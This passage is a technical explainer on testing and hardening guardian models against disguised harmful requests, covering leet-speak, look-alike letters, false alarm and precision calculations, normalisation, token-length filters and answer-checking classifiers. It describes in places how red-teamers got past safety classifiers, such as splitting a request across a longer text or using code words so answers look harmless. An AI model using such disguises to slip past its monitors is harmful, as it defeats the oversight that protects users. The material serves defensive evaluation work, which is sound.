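An operator could go further and put a key in the criterion, explaining for instance that 3 stands for "e" and 4 for "a". This might help a model that reasons in writing, because it could use the key to spell out the message before judging it. But a key covers only the disguises the operator thought of. None of the evaluations described here tests this approach.

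A criterion that mentions both fraud and disguise could do worse than have no effect. A model that can't decode the message can still detect its odd spelling, and it might answer yes because half of the criterion clearly fits. It would then flag the baker, just as it would with a criterion about disguise alone. This would be a case of the keyword matching that Zhang and colleagues found in policies with many rules.

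The YuFeng-XGuard report gives some idea of what such mistakes might look like. When testers added a new category of banned goods, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had a precision of 0.99 but a recall of 0.64, so it rarely raised a false alarm but missed about a third of the violations. When they broadened or narrowed existing categories, its recall was 0.95 but its precision was 0.52, so nearly half of its flags were wrong. YuFeng-XGuard did better on this second test, with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.89.

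A combined criterion is a narrowed harm category, since it covers only harmful requests that are disguised. If models handle it like the other narrowed categories, they will often apply it too broadly. Mistakenly flagging a plain request for fraud would still help the operator, who wants to catch that request anyway, but flagging harmless leet-speak would not. The published precision figures don't separate these two kinds of mistake, and they come from policies unrelated to spelling.

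On balance, mentioning the disguise in the criterion is worth trying when the model can already read it. The lowest-risk way is to add "even if digits or symbols replace some of its letters" to the harm criterion, because a model that takes the addition too literally should still flag plain requests. If the model can't read the disguise, the operator needs a different model or a way to decode the text first. In that case, a higher detection rate after rewording the criterion is suspect.

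### Testing the criterion and the disguise together

A direct test would give one guardian model the same messages under several criteria. Maddula's method for preparing the messages would suit this test because a program converted each plain request into the other surface forms by fixed rules, which kept the request itself the same. The test would also need harmless messages on similar topics, converted by the same rules.

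If the disguised messages come with a note explaining the code, testers also need a version that pairs the note with the plain message. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) uses this design on four chat models and points out that comparing only plain and encoded prompts attributes the note's effect to the encoding. A guardian model might likewise flag a message because it says "decode this", even if the text that follows is readable.

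Suppose a model with an ordinary harm criterion flags 50 of 100 harmful leet-speak messages and 5 of 100 harmless ones. Testers then add a mention of leet-speak to the criterion. These invented results show how they could interpret the change.

| Harmful leet-speak flagged (of 100) | Harmless leet-speak flagged (of 100) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | The mention has no effect. |
| 80 | 6 | The model can read the messages and now recognises more of the harm. |
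| 80 | 60 | The model is mostly reacting to the spelling. |

The second and third results have the same detection rate, so a test without harmless leet-speak could not tell them apart.

The testers should also record risk scores, because a reworded criterion can raise the scores of all messages. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold, which the operator could do without rewording the criterion. To rule this out, the testers can set a separate threshold for each criterion so that the false alarm rates on harmless leet-speak are equal, and then compare detection rates. If the model still catches more harmful messages with the new wording, the wording has improved its ability to tell them from harmless ones.

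## How well are disguised harmful requests told apart from harmless text?

Disguise usually makes guardian models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and a rising detection rate can hide this. In the Russian test by Oblakov and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 caught 62% of harmful requests in plain writing and 84% after the testers altered the text. But the share of harmless requests it flagged also rose, from 7% to 24%. Llama Guard 3 flagged more harmless requests too.

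### Why the detection rate misleads on its own

A test without harmless messages can't show whether a model flags all odd spelling. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that one of their own test sets has this weakness, since all 156 of its requests are attempts to manipulate a chatbot. Their model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, caught 91% of them, but a model that always answered "unsafe" would have caught them all.

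Adding harmless messages to a test set solves the problem only if the score gives them enough weight. On XSafety, one of the public test sets in the same comparison of 35 guardian models, three models had F1 scores of 72, 73 and 96 while flagging at least 97.5% of the harmless messages. Among the 31 models that flagged less than 95% of the harmless messages, the best F1 was 67.5.

*DecipherGuard* (2025), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, criticises measures that count only attacks and uses a score that also counts harmless prompts left unflagged. Its test has 2,000 safe prompts, 1,879 unsafe prompts in their original form and 18,790 jailbreak prompts. There are exactly ten times as many jailbreak prompts as unsafe originals, which suggests that the team disguised only the unsafe prompts. If so, a model could still do well by flagging every disguised prompt as harmful.

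A low false alarm rate can mislead, since a filter that flags nothing has a rate of zero. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other defences flagged one and three. The paper attributes the lower numbers to more permissive rules, which also let more attacks through.

### Harmless text that looks disguised

People write many harmless things that resemble leet-speak or encoded text:

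- names in games and chats, such as "N1ghtW0lf"
- product codes and abbreviations, such as "mp3" or "k8s" (programmers' shorthand for the software Kubernetes)
- typing errors, including whole sentences typed with the wrong keyboard layout
- program code, file names and colour codes such as "#ff6347"
- mixed scripts, such as the Greek letter in "5 μm" or a Russian brand name in an English sentence

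None of the evaluations described here reports how often a guardian model flags gamer names or product codes. The closest figures come from Oblakov and colleagues, who altered 450 harmless and 345 harmful requests in eight ways. The table shows HiveTraceGuard-Pro's error rate on each version.

| Alteration | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| All lower case | 3.3 | 4.6 |
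| Random symbols inserted | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| Informal rewrite | 10.7 | 30.7 |
| Random symbols in place of letters | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Russian in Latin letters | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| All capitals | 17.3 | 7.0 |
| Random capitals | 19.3 | 13.6 |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 26.2 | 12.5 |

Several of these alterations also occur in ordinary messages. People leave caps lock on, forget to switch keyboard layouts, or write Russian in Latin letters because their device has no Cyrillic keyboard. Writing text in all capitals more than tripled the false alarm rate, even though every word remained readable.

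Leet-speak is missing from the table because the developers used it in training but not in testing. The model's fixed policy also lists "leet/base64 hiding request" as an attack (base64 is a common encoding), without specifying whether the hidden request has to be harmful. A model that applied this line literally would flag the baker's message.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents that make payments, tested an input scanner on deliberately varied harmless texts. The scanner flagged six of them (12%): two policy texts in Hebrew, two texts containing both program code and payment terms, and two tutorials with numbered steps. At least some of these mistakes came from fixed text patterns, which guardian models don't use, so the 12% may not apply to them. Operators could still usefully include texts like these in their own tests.

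Researchers have paid more attention to suspicious words than to suspicious spelling. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduces NotInject, a set of harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks. Its team ranked words by frequency in attack prompts and in ordinary ones, picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks, and removed misidentified words. Language models then wrote 113 harmless sentences with one such word, 113 with two and 113 with three. A tester could build a similar set for spelling by finding character patterns common in disguised attacks and collecting harmless messages that contain them.

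Suspicious words can outweigh the rest of a message in a guardian model's verdict. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, revealed requests to four guardian models a little at a time and tracked the probability of "unsafe". In their examples, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving the phrase within the sentence could reverse it. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark of guardian models for text, images and sound, also found the models over-sensitive to superficial features of language.

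This makes the effect of leet-speak on harmless text hard to predict. Odd spelling may raise the score by looking suspicious, or lower it by breaking up a word that would have caused a false alarm in plain spelling.

### The paired test

The test in the previous section uses harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised form. The harmless ones should match the harmful ones in topic, because a model could otherwise separate them by topic alone. For a criterion about fraud, a good harmless request would ask how to report a fake invoice. Oblakov and colleagues match requests about drugs with requests about pharmacology in this way.

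The model judges 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, each in two surface forms, against three criteria, which gives 2,400 verdicts. Leet-speak generated by programs is more regular than what people write, so an operator should also include oddly written harmless messages from real users.

*CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a medical benchmark, is a precedent for disguising harmful and harmless prompts alike. Language models wrote prompts at four levels of harm, from harmless to severe, under eight principles such as patient privacy, and 5,340 remained after near-duplicates were removed. Language models then rewrote each prompt in three ways: as an indirect question, as a role-play, and with key words swapped for unrelated ones. The word-swapping instructions applied to harmless prompts too, so that the presence of a disguise wouldn't reveal the correct answer. After filtering and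 human review, the benchmark had about 18,000 prompts.

Chen and colleagues tested 26 chat models and counted both refusals and cautious answers as treating a prompt as harmful. As expected, disguise made harmful prompts look less harmful to the models, but it also made harmless prompts look more suspicious. These results do not apply directly to guardian models, or to leet-speak, since the disguise replaced whole words instead of altering their spelling. Each disguised prompt also came with a key and an instruction to decode it, and a model might have reacted to that instruction rather than to the strange wording.

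The overall scores in *CARES* also show why testers should report the four groups separately. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had an accuracy of 0.74, an F1 of 0.85 and a score of 0.71 on the benchmark's own safety measure. About a quarter of the prompts were harmless when the team generated them. If that share stayed the same, a model that refused everything would have scored about 0.75, 0.86 and 0.75, higher than all 26 models on all three measures.

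The paired test gives four rates: detection and false alarms on plain text, and the same two on disguised text. Under a harm criterion, an operator can read them as follows:

- If detection and false alarms both fall with disguise, the model has probably given all disguised messages lower scores. A fall in detection from 90% to 60% and in false alarms from 10% to 2% would fit this pattern.
- If both rise, the model has probably given all disguised messages higher scores, as Llama Guard 4 did.
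- If detection falls while false alarms stay level or rise, the model has become worse at telling the two groups apart.
- If the model flags disguised harmful and disguised harmless messages equally often, its verdicts on disguised text say nothing about harm, even if it flags 95% of both.

### Shifted scores and lost separation

An operator can correct a shift in all scores by moving the threshold. But if the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. These invented risk scores show the difference for two models that score plain messages the same.

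| Messages | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, both models | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Disguised, model A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Disguised, model B | 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.20, 0.05 |

Model A separates disguised harmful messages from harmless ones better than model B does, even though at a threshold of 0.5 it catches none of the four harmful messages and model B catches one. Model A scores every harmful message higher than every harmless one, so its AUC on disguised text is 1, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches all four harmful messages without a false alarm. Model B's AUC is 0.63. At a threshold of 0.2, it catches three harmful messages and flags two of the four harmless ones.

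Even with model A, an operator who applies the threshold of 0.2 to all messages will also flag the plain harmless message that scored 0.30. To avoid this, the operator needs a separate threshold for disguised messages and some way to recognise them, such as Zychlinski and Kainan's count of characters per token.

#### Estimating separation from two rates

AUC requires risk scores. When a test reports only detection and false alarm rates, a formula from signal detection theory gives a rough substitute:

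separation = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The separation estimates how far apart the average harmful and the average harmless message are, assuming that the scores (or some rescaled version of them) form two bell curves of equal width. Moving the threshold then changes both rates but not the separation. A separation of 0 means the model can't tell the groups apart.

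For Llama Guard 4, the separation on plain Russian requests is *z*(0.62) − *z*(0.07) = 0.31 + 1.48, or about 1.8. On altered requests, it is 0.99 + 0.71, or 1.7. The table applies the formula to several models from Oblakov and colleagues' comparison, with rates in percent.

| Guardian model | Detected, plain | Detected, altered | False alarms, plain | False alarms, altered | Separation, plain | Separation, altered |
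|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 92 | 85 | 3 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 90 | 79 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| SingGuard (2B) | 88 | 76 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6B) | 95 | 87 | 2 | 13 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Shieldstral (3B) | 87 | 76 | 4 | 8 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 57 | 62 | 2 | 8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 62 | 84 | 7 | 24 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

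Llama Guard 4 detected almost as many altered requests as Qwen3Guard, but its separation was among the lowest in the table. If an operator raised its threshold until false alarms on altered text fell back to 7%, it would catch about 59% of the harmful requests, slightly fewer than in plain writing. Its scores seem to have shifted upwards on altered text, with little change in how well they separate harmful requests from harmless text. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had the highest detection rate on altered text but lost more separation than any other model in the table.

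The table probably exaggerates some of the losses. Only 450 of the 4,234 requests in the plain harmless group also appear in altered form, and those 450 seem to be harder than average. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of the full group but 5.3% of the 450. When only matched requests are compared, its separation still drops sharply, from 3.4 to 2.2.

Averages over eight alterations can also hide opposite errors. For HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the wrong keyboard layout and the informal rewrite both give a separation of about 1.8, but the wrong layout mainly causes false alarms and the informal rewrite mainly causes misses. No single threshold suits both, because a higher one would suit the wrong layout and a lower one the informal rewrite.

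Oblakov and colleagues also searched for a better threshold for their model. The best single threshold across their three development sets was 0.532, close to the default of 0.5, and it raised the average F1 by less than 0.001. Using a separate threshold for each set gained at most 0.003. On one group of chatbot replies, however, a new threshold raised F1 by 0.061, so part of the problem there was a shift in the model's scores.

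Detectors that use a chat model's internal signals also struggle to tell jailbreaks from harmless text. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested such detectors and found that, without recalibration, most produced far more false alarms on harmless prompts about sensitive topics than on ordinary ones. The same detectors also missed jailbreaks optimised against them. Raising the threshold for flagging a prompt would reduce the false alarms but let more jailbreaks through.

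### False alarms in recent comparisons

How often a guardian model flags harmless text depends heavily on the text. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which introduces a defence against jailbreaks, reports a false alarm rate of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Llama Guard 4's rate was 70 times as high on Oblakov and colleagues' plain Russian requests and 240 times as high on the altered ones. Llama Guard 4's low rate in *GuardrailAgent* also came with weak detection, as it stopped only 54% of the paper's jailbreak prompts from real use.

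*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of risky medical questions, tested two small guardian models as filters in front of a chatbot. Both blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but they differed on harmless clinical questions. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 blocked 6.4% of these, while the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%.

Guardian models raise more false alarms on test sets designed to provoke them than on ordinary traffic. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of a new guardian model flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of real harmless text queries, fewer than Qwen3Guard did. On two sets of harmless prompts meant to look risky, XSTest and OR-Bench, one version flagged 6.1% and the others 13.6% to 15.4%. In Oblakov and colleagues' comparison of 35 models, the median false alarm rate was 10% on XSTest and 58% on a hard part of OR-Bench. Wu and colleagues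 also found that some of the 18 guardian models they tested blocked large amounts of safe content.

Of these comparisons, only the Russian one gives false alarm rates for the same harmless requests in plain and altered spelling. It comes from the developer of one of the models, its test data are not public, and no outside group has reproduced it. *PGuard* and *GuardrailAgent* also present their teams' own products. There is therefore little evidence on how often guardian models flag harmless disguised text, and these comparisons include none for English leet-speak.

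### How many flags are correct

Precision falls sharply when harmful messages are rare, as the invented counts in the first section showed, and measured rates give a similar result. Padhi and colleagues report a 68% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate for the larger Granite Guardian 3.0. At those rates, 10,000 messages of which 100 are harmful would produce 68 correct flags and 990 false ones, a precision of about 6% (68 / 1,058). A reviewer would read 15 or 16 flagged messages for each harmful one.

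In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the share of messages that are harmful, then

precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The next table uses the same 10,000 messages and figures from the tests described above, on the assumption that the test rates would hold in the operator's traffic.

| Guardian model | Test text | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
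|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (8B) | combined harm tests | 68 | 990 | 6% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6B) | altered Russian requests | 87 | 1,287 | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | clinical questions | 98 | 634 | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | altered Russian requests | 85 | 495 | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | altered Russian requests | 79 | 297 | 21% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | clinical questions | 98 | 129 | 43% |

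Newer models do better than Granite Guardian 3.0 in some of these rows, but the tests differ too much to rank the models. Better detection alone can't solve the problem, because even a model that caught all 100 harmful messages would have a precision of only 17% to 21% at the false alarm rates that *PGuard* reports for real queries. For about half of Granite Guardian 3.0's flags to be correct at a detection rate of 68%, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.7%.

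Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is misleading when successful attacks are rare. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant. Only 0.814% of the attempts in the first phase and 0.337% in the second succeeded completely. A model that predicted that every attempt would fail would be more than 99% accurate without identifying any successful attack.

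A guardian model's precision on disguised text, meaning the share of its flags that are correct, depends on what proportion of the *disguised* messages are harmful, which varies by site. Suppose a model flags 80% of harmful leet-speak messages and 20% of harmless ones. If a bank's chatbot receives 100 leet-speak messages and 50 are harmful, the model makes 40 correct flags and 10 false ones, a precision of 80%. If a gaming forum receives 1,000 such messages and 5 are harmful, the model makes 4 correct flags and 199 false ones, a precision of about 2%.

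An average false alarm rate can also hide which users are wrongly flagged most often. Suppose an operator receives 9,900 harmless messages, 500 of them in leet-speak, and the model flags 40% of the leet-speak messages but only 1% of the rest. It wrongly flags 294 messages, an overall rate of only about 3%. But people writing in leet-speak sent 200 of those 294, even though they sent only about 5% of all the harmless messages.

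### How many messages a test needs

A rate measured on a small test can differ a lot from the true rate. For a measured rate *p* on *n* independent messages, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model detects 90% of 200 harmful messages, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With 50 messages it is about 8 points, so the true detection rate could easily be 82% or 98%. The formula for these margins becomes unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval, a more careful method, gives a range of 79% to 96% for 45 detections in 50. For the 12% false alarm rate in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, the Wilson interval is 5.6% to 23.8%.

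A model that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false alarm rate above zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 harmless messages would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none in 300 therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. A rate just under 1% could still produce about 99 false flags in the example above, more than Granite Guardian's 68 correct ones. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after *n* harmless messages without a false alarm is 3 / *n*, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 messages.

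The test messages also have to resemble the harmless text the operator is concerned about. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a probe for encoded text that raised no false alarms on 1,489 chatbot responses, which puts the false alarm rate below 0.25% by a slightly stricter method. The paper warns that this limit doesn't apply to harmless text that resembles an encoding. An operator who wants to know how often gamer names raise false alarms has to test several hundred gamer names, because the rate can't be measured on ordinary sentences, even thousands of them.

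HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies (56%) in a set that Oblakov and colleagues had held back until the end of development. The sample is small, so the Wilson interval is wide, from 45% to 67%, but even its lower end is far above the 4% and 19% that the team had measured on two earlier sets of replies.

Testing 50 requests in ten disguises each produces 500 verdicts, but the result is much less certain than one from 500 different requests. This is because a model that fails to recognise a particular kind of fraud, for example, will probably miss a request for it in all ten disguises.

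Testers comparing two criteria should run both on the same messages and count the verdicts that changed. Suppose a new wording raises detection from 80 to 90 of 100 messages, catching 12 that the old one missed and missing 2 that the old one caught. The changed verdicts are stronger evidence of an improvement than the two detection rates, whose margins of error overlap. If the two wordings were equally good, a split at least that uneven among 14 changed verdicts would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

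## What makes a guardian model more robust to disguised text?

Software can restore ordinary spelling before a guardian model judges a message. In a Polish test, this undid most of the damage from leet-speak. Restoring the spelling works with almost any criterion, but only on disguises that the programmer anticipated. Developers can also train a guardian model on disguised examples, though some models trained this way have a fixed policy that the operator can't rewrite. If a disguised request gets through, a check on the main model's answer may still catch it.

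### Restoring ordinary spelling

The simplest way to normalise leet-speak is to replace each digit with a letter from a fixed table. *Who Said What to Whom?* (2026), which describes a system for detecting abuse in game chats, uses a table in which 1 becomes "i", 3 becomes "e", 4 becomes "a", 5 becomes "s" and 7 becomes "t". This turns "Fr35h br34d 15 r34dy 47 53v3n" back into the baker's exact sentence. The replacement takes almost no computing time, and the guardian model then receives familiar tokens.

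The substitution table also changes real numbers, so "Table for 4 at 7" becomes "Table for a at t". If the program skips standalone numbers, the baker's sentence comes out as "Fresh bread 15 ready 47 seven", because "15" and "47" stood for "is" and "at".

Some digits also stand for more than one letter. In the leet-speak that Zychlinski and Kainan generated for their tests, both "i" and "l" become 1, so a program that reverses it has to guess. Given "Th15 1oaf", a table that turns 1 into "i" produces "This ioaf", and one that turns 1 into "l" produces "Thls loaf". A language model could choose the right letter from context, but it could also misread the whole message, as Mistral 7B did when it turned an encoded request into a recipe.

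Look-alike letters from other alphabets need a separate conversion table. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a normalisation method called NFKC that replaces variants such as extra-wide Latin letters with the usual ones. It leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged because that is a separate letter. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that look-alike letters fooled a detector of machine-written text 41% of the time with or without NFKC, so the team added a table that maps Cyrillic letters to Latin ones. Such a table would garble real Russian, so an operator with Russian-speaking users should apply it only to words that mix the two alphabets.

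In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) measured how much normalisation helps a safety classifier of the same name. The Polish model has 124 million parameters and five built-in categories, such as hate and crime. The team altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and ran the classifier on them with and without normalisation. Their normalisation program reverses look-alike letters, leet-speak, added spaces and repeated characters, but leaves numbers and web addresses alone. The table shows the average F1 across the five categories and the percentage of decisions that differed from those on the unaltered prompts. It omits the removal of Polish accents, which the program deliberately doesn't reverse.

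| Alteration | F1, altered | F1, restored | Decisions changed, altered | Decisions changed, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Leet-speak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

F1 on the plain prompts was 0.496, about the best normalisation could achieve here. Normalisation recovered roughly 70% of the F1 lost to leet-speak and just over half of that lost to the heavy combination.

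Górski and colleagues call the test a partly closed loop, because their program reverses alterations they made themselves. Someone who invents a new spelling would probably do more damage. Also, all 520 prompts were harmful, so the test doesn't show how often the restored version of a harmless message causes a false alarm.

An operator who doesn't trust the restored text can have the guardian model judge both the original and the restored version, and flag the message if either verdict is yes. A request that the model recognises in its original form is then flagged even if the restoration is bad. The drawback is more false alarms. If the model wrongly flags 4% of harmless messages in each form, the combined rate lies between 4% and 8%. Judging twice also doubles the computation, although the software can skip the second check when normalisation changed nothing, as with most plain messages.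 Górski and colleagues did not test this option.

### Counting characters per token

Normalisation can't undo an unfamiliar code, but software can often detect that a message contains one. Zychlinski and Kainan's filter does this with a single average:

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

Disguised text scores low because tokenizers cut it into more and shorter pieces. With the cuts shown earlier, the baker's sentence gives:

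- Plain: 29 characters / 6 tokens ≈ 4.8
- Leet-speak: 29 characters / 15 tokens ≈ 1.9

The filter flags any message below a threshold. The best thresholds that Zychlinski and Kainan found for four tokenizers were between 2.69 and 2.92, so the filter would flag only the leet-speak version.

The filter was tested on about 20,000 English prompts, each in plain form and in five disguises: leet-speak, a letter-shifting cipher, reversed text and two encodings. It was 99.4% to 99.8% accurate on leet-speak. That is probably close to a best case, because the thresholds seem to have been chosen on the same prompts and the test's leet-speak replaces every letter that has a substitute in its table.

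If a writer disguises only one word, the rest of the sentence raises the average number of characters per token. "Fresh br34d is ready at seven" might have 8 tokens, or about 3.6 characters per token, and would pass as ordinary text. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest averaging over a sliding window of a few tokens, so that a short disguised passage stands out. They give an example but report no accuracy figures for this method. It would presumably also flag more harmless numbers and abbreviations.

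Besides harmless leet-speak, the filter would catch ordinary text that tokenizers split into short pieces, such as order numbers, web addresses and some program code. "Order B7-4419 ships 12/03" has 25 characters and perhaps 11 tokens, or about 2.3 characters per token. Even "ok" scores at most 2, so an operator should exempt very short messages.

Chinese and Arabic texts also score low. Zychlinski and Kainan recognise them with a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2, which splits a three-character Chinese greeting into six tokens. The software decodes each token separately into at least one character, so the total is higher than the number of characters in the message. With leet-speak, the two numbers are equal. The filter can then avoid flagging Chinese and Arabic, but the tests did not cover disguised text in these languages.

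The filter adds almost no computation, since software has to tokenize the message for the model anyway. It also catches a lot of harmless text, so an operator should use it to decide which messages need extra checks, not which ones to refuse.

### Training on disguised examples

If developers add disguised text only to the harmful half of a training set, the guardian model learns to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm. Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, and the developers rewrite 200 of the harmful ones in leet-speak. The model can then classify all 200 correctly by detecting digits inside words. If the developers also rewrite 200 harmless messages, half of the leet-speak messages are harmful, the same share as in the whole set. The spelling then carries no information about the label, so the model has to use the content.

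*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a July report from the company Astroware AI, applies this idea on a large scale. HaloGuard is a guardian model for user messages, with versions of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. For each kind of harmful request, language models wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic and similar words but a different purpose. A counterpart to a request for help with fraud might ask how investigators detect it. A program then altered the harmful and harmless requests in the same ways, by changing capitals and spacing, inserting look-alike characters, reversing or encoding the text, or wrapping it in a table or code block.

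The team altered 210,396 source records in this way. The pool containing these records supplied a final dataset of about 1.26 million. A language model had added a role-play, a claim of authority or a similar framing to 74,419 records, and 25,558 records had both kinds of change. Leet-speak isn't named in the main list of changes, but it is in the list for translated texts in the Latin alphabet. According to the report, the alterations are meant to familiarize the model with common disguises, not to teach it to decode arbitrary ones.

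*HaloGuard 1.0* does not compare versions trained with and without the altered records or give separate scores for disguised text, so it is unknown whether the alterations improved the smaller model's verdicts on leet-speak. They evidently didn't prevent good results on mostly ordinary prompts, since that model's average F1 on seven public test sets was 90.9.

The team's experience with foreign languages gives some indirect evidence. In an early version, they translated only the harmful examples. The model then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty, as one would expect if it had learned to associate Chinese script with harm. They fixed this by translating harmless examples too.

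The fix worked only partly. In the multilingual test, the smaller model still flagged 69% of harmless prompts in Indian languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16% to 23% in the other groups, including English. The report attributes this to the two groups' small share of harmful training examples (29% and 30%), but the share was even smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean together (25%), where the model flagged only 23% of harmless prompts. A more likely reason is that the model is less capable in some languages. If so, balancing the training data can remove a misleading clue without enabling the model to interpret the text, and the same could happen with a difficult disguise.

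Training alone may not be enough even for a familiar disguise. Baszta's developers included leet-speak in the training data, yet leet-speak still lowered the model's F1 from 0.496 to 0.415, and normalisation recovered most of that loss. Training on disguised text and normalising text at the time of judging therefore seem to work well together. However, developers should not normalise the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, reports that this removes the disguised examples the model could have learned from. Its team originally normalised text at both stages, but now does so only when judging.

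New disguises will appear after training, so the HaloGuard team also retrains the model in weekly cycles. Outside testers spend four days trying to get harmful requests past it in ordinary or encoded English, including leet-speak. The developers then spend three days retraining it on the successful attempts. The team has not yet published figures showing how much the model improves with each cycle.

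### Checking the main model's answer

A guardian model that can't decode a request may still be able to judge a plainly written answer to it. To check answers, the operator has to reword the criterion, for instance from "The message asks for help with fraud" to "The reply gives help with fraud". The guardian model then reads every answer as well as every request, which takes more computing power. The system must also hold back the answer until the check is finished, or be ready to stop it partway.

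Checking only the answer fails when the answer is disguised too. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to call flour "snow" and the oven "the cave". The answer "Leave the snow in the cave for forty minutes" makes little sense on its own, but a guardian model that has also read the request can recognise a baking instruction.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem. The company's earlier system (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) had one classifier for requests and another for answers. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations. Testers later got past it with answers that looked harmless unless one knew the request. They also scattered pieces of a request through a longer text, so that the harm became visible only when the main model began to put them together.

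The new "exchange classifier" checks the request first, then checks the answer alongside the request as the main model writes it. Testers looked for methods that would get detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts against a version of the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate.

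These counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about one time in four. The new system also used a larger model to read the answers, which may explain part of any real improvement. The new system cost about 50% more to run than the earlier one.

Disguise can also make the main model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the methods to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Some disguised requests would produce poor answers even if every check missed them. But the gap between the two methods suggests that an attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

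Checking answers doesn't help where there is no answer to check, such as on a forum. It can also come too late for an AI agent that acts on a request before writing anything. HaloGuard can't check answers because its developers trained it only on prompts.

### A fast filter in front of a slow model

A slow guardian model that reasons from the policy would be expensive to run on every message. Operators can therefore run a fast filter on everything and send only suspicious messages to the slow model. Many false alarms from the fast filter are acceptable because each one leads to one more check and doesn't by itself block the user.

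Cunningham and colleagues built such a system with a first model that used about a third as much compute as the second. The first model passed on roughly 10% of the traffic, so the system used on average about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 of the compute that the second model alone would have used. It used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier, though much of the saving came from a newer, more efficient second model. Testers found 5 serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. A later version used a probe on the main model's activations as its first stage and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

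A disguised request that the fast filter misses never reaches the slow model. If the filter forwards 60% of leet-speak fraud requests and the slow model recognises 95% of those, the system catches only 57%. This is a serious problem when the fast filter is a small model that reads disguised text badly. An operator can reduce it by also sending the slow model every message with few characters per token, whatever the fast filter's result. Suppose 300 of 10,000 messages are in leet-speak, and the characters-per-token check catches nearly all of these along with 1% of the rest. The slow model then gets about 400 additional messages, or 4% of the traffic.

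A guardian model can serve as its own fast filter. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the team at Ant Group that developed SingGuard, describes a two-mode guardian model for AI agents. In the fast mode, small classifiers use the model's internal representation of a message to classify it in about 50 milliseconds. In the slow mode, the model writes out its reasoning about messages that need a closer look. Since both modes use the same model, the fast one may read disguised text better than a much smaller filter would, although it can't write the message out in plain text first.

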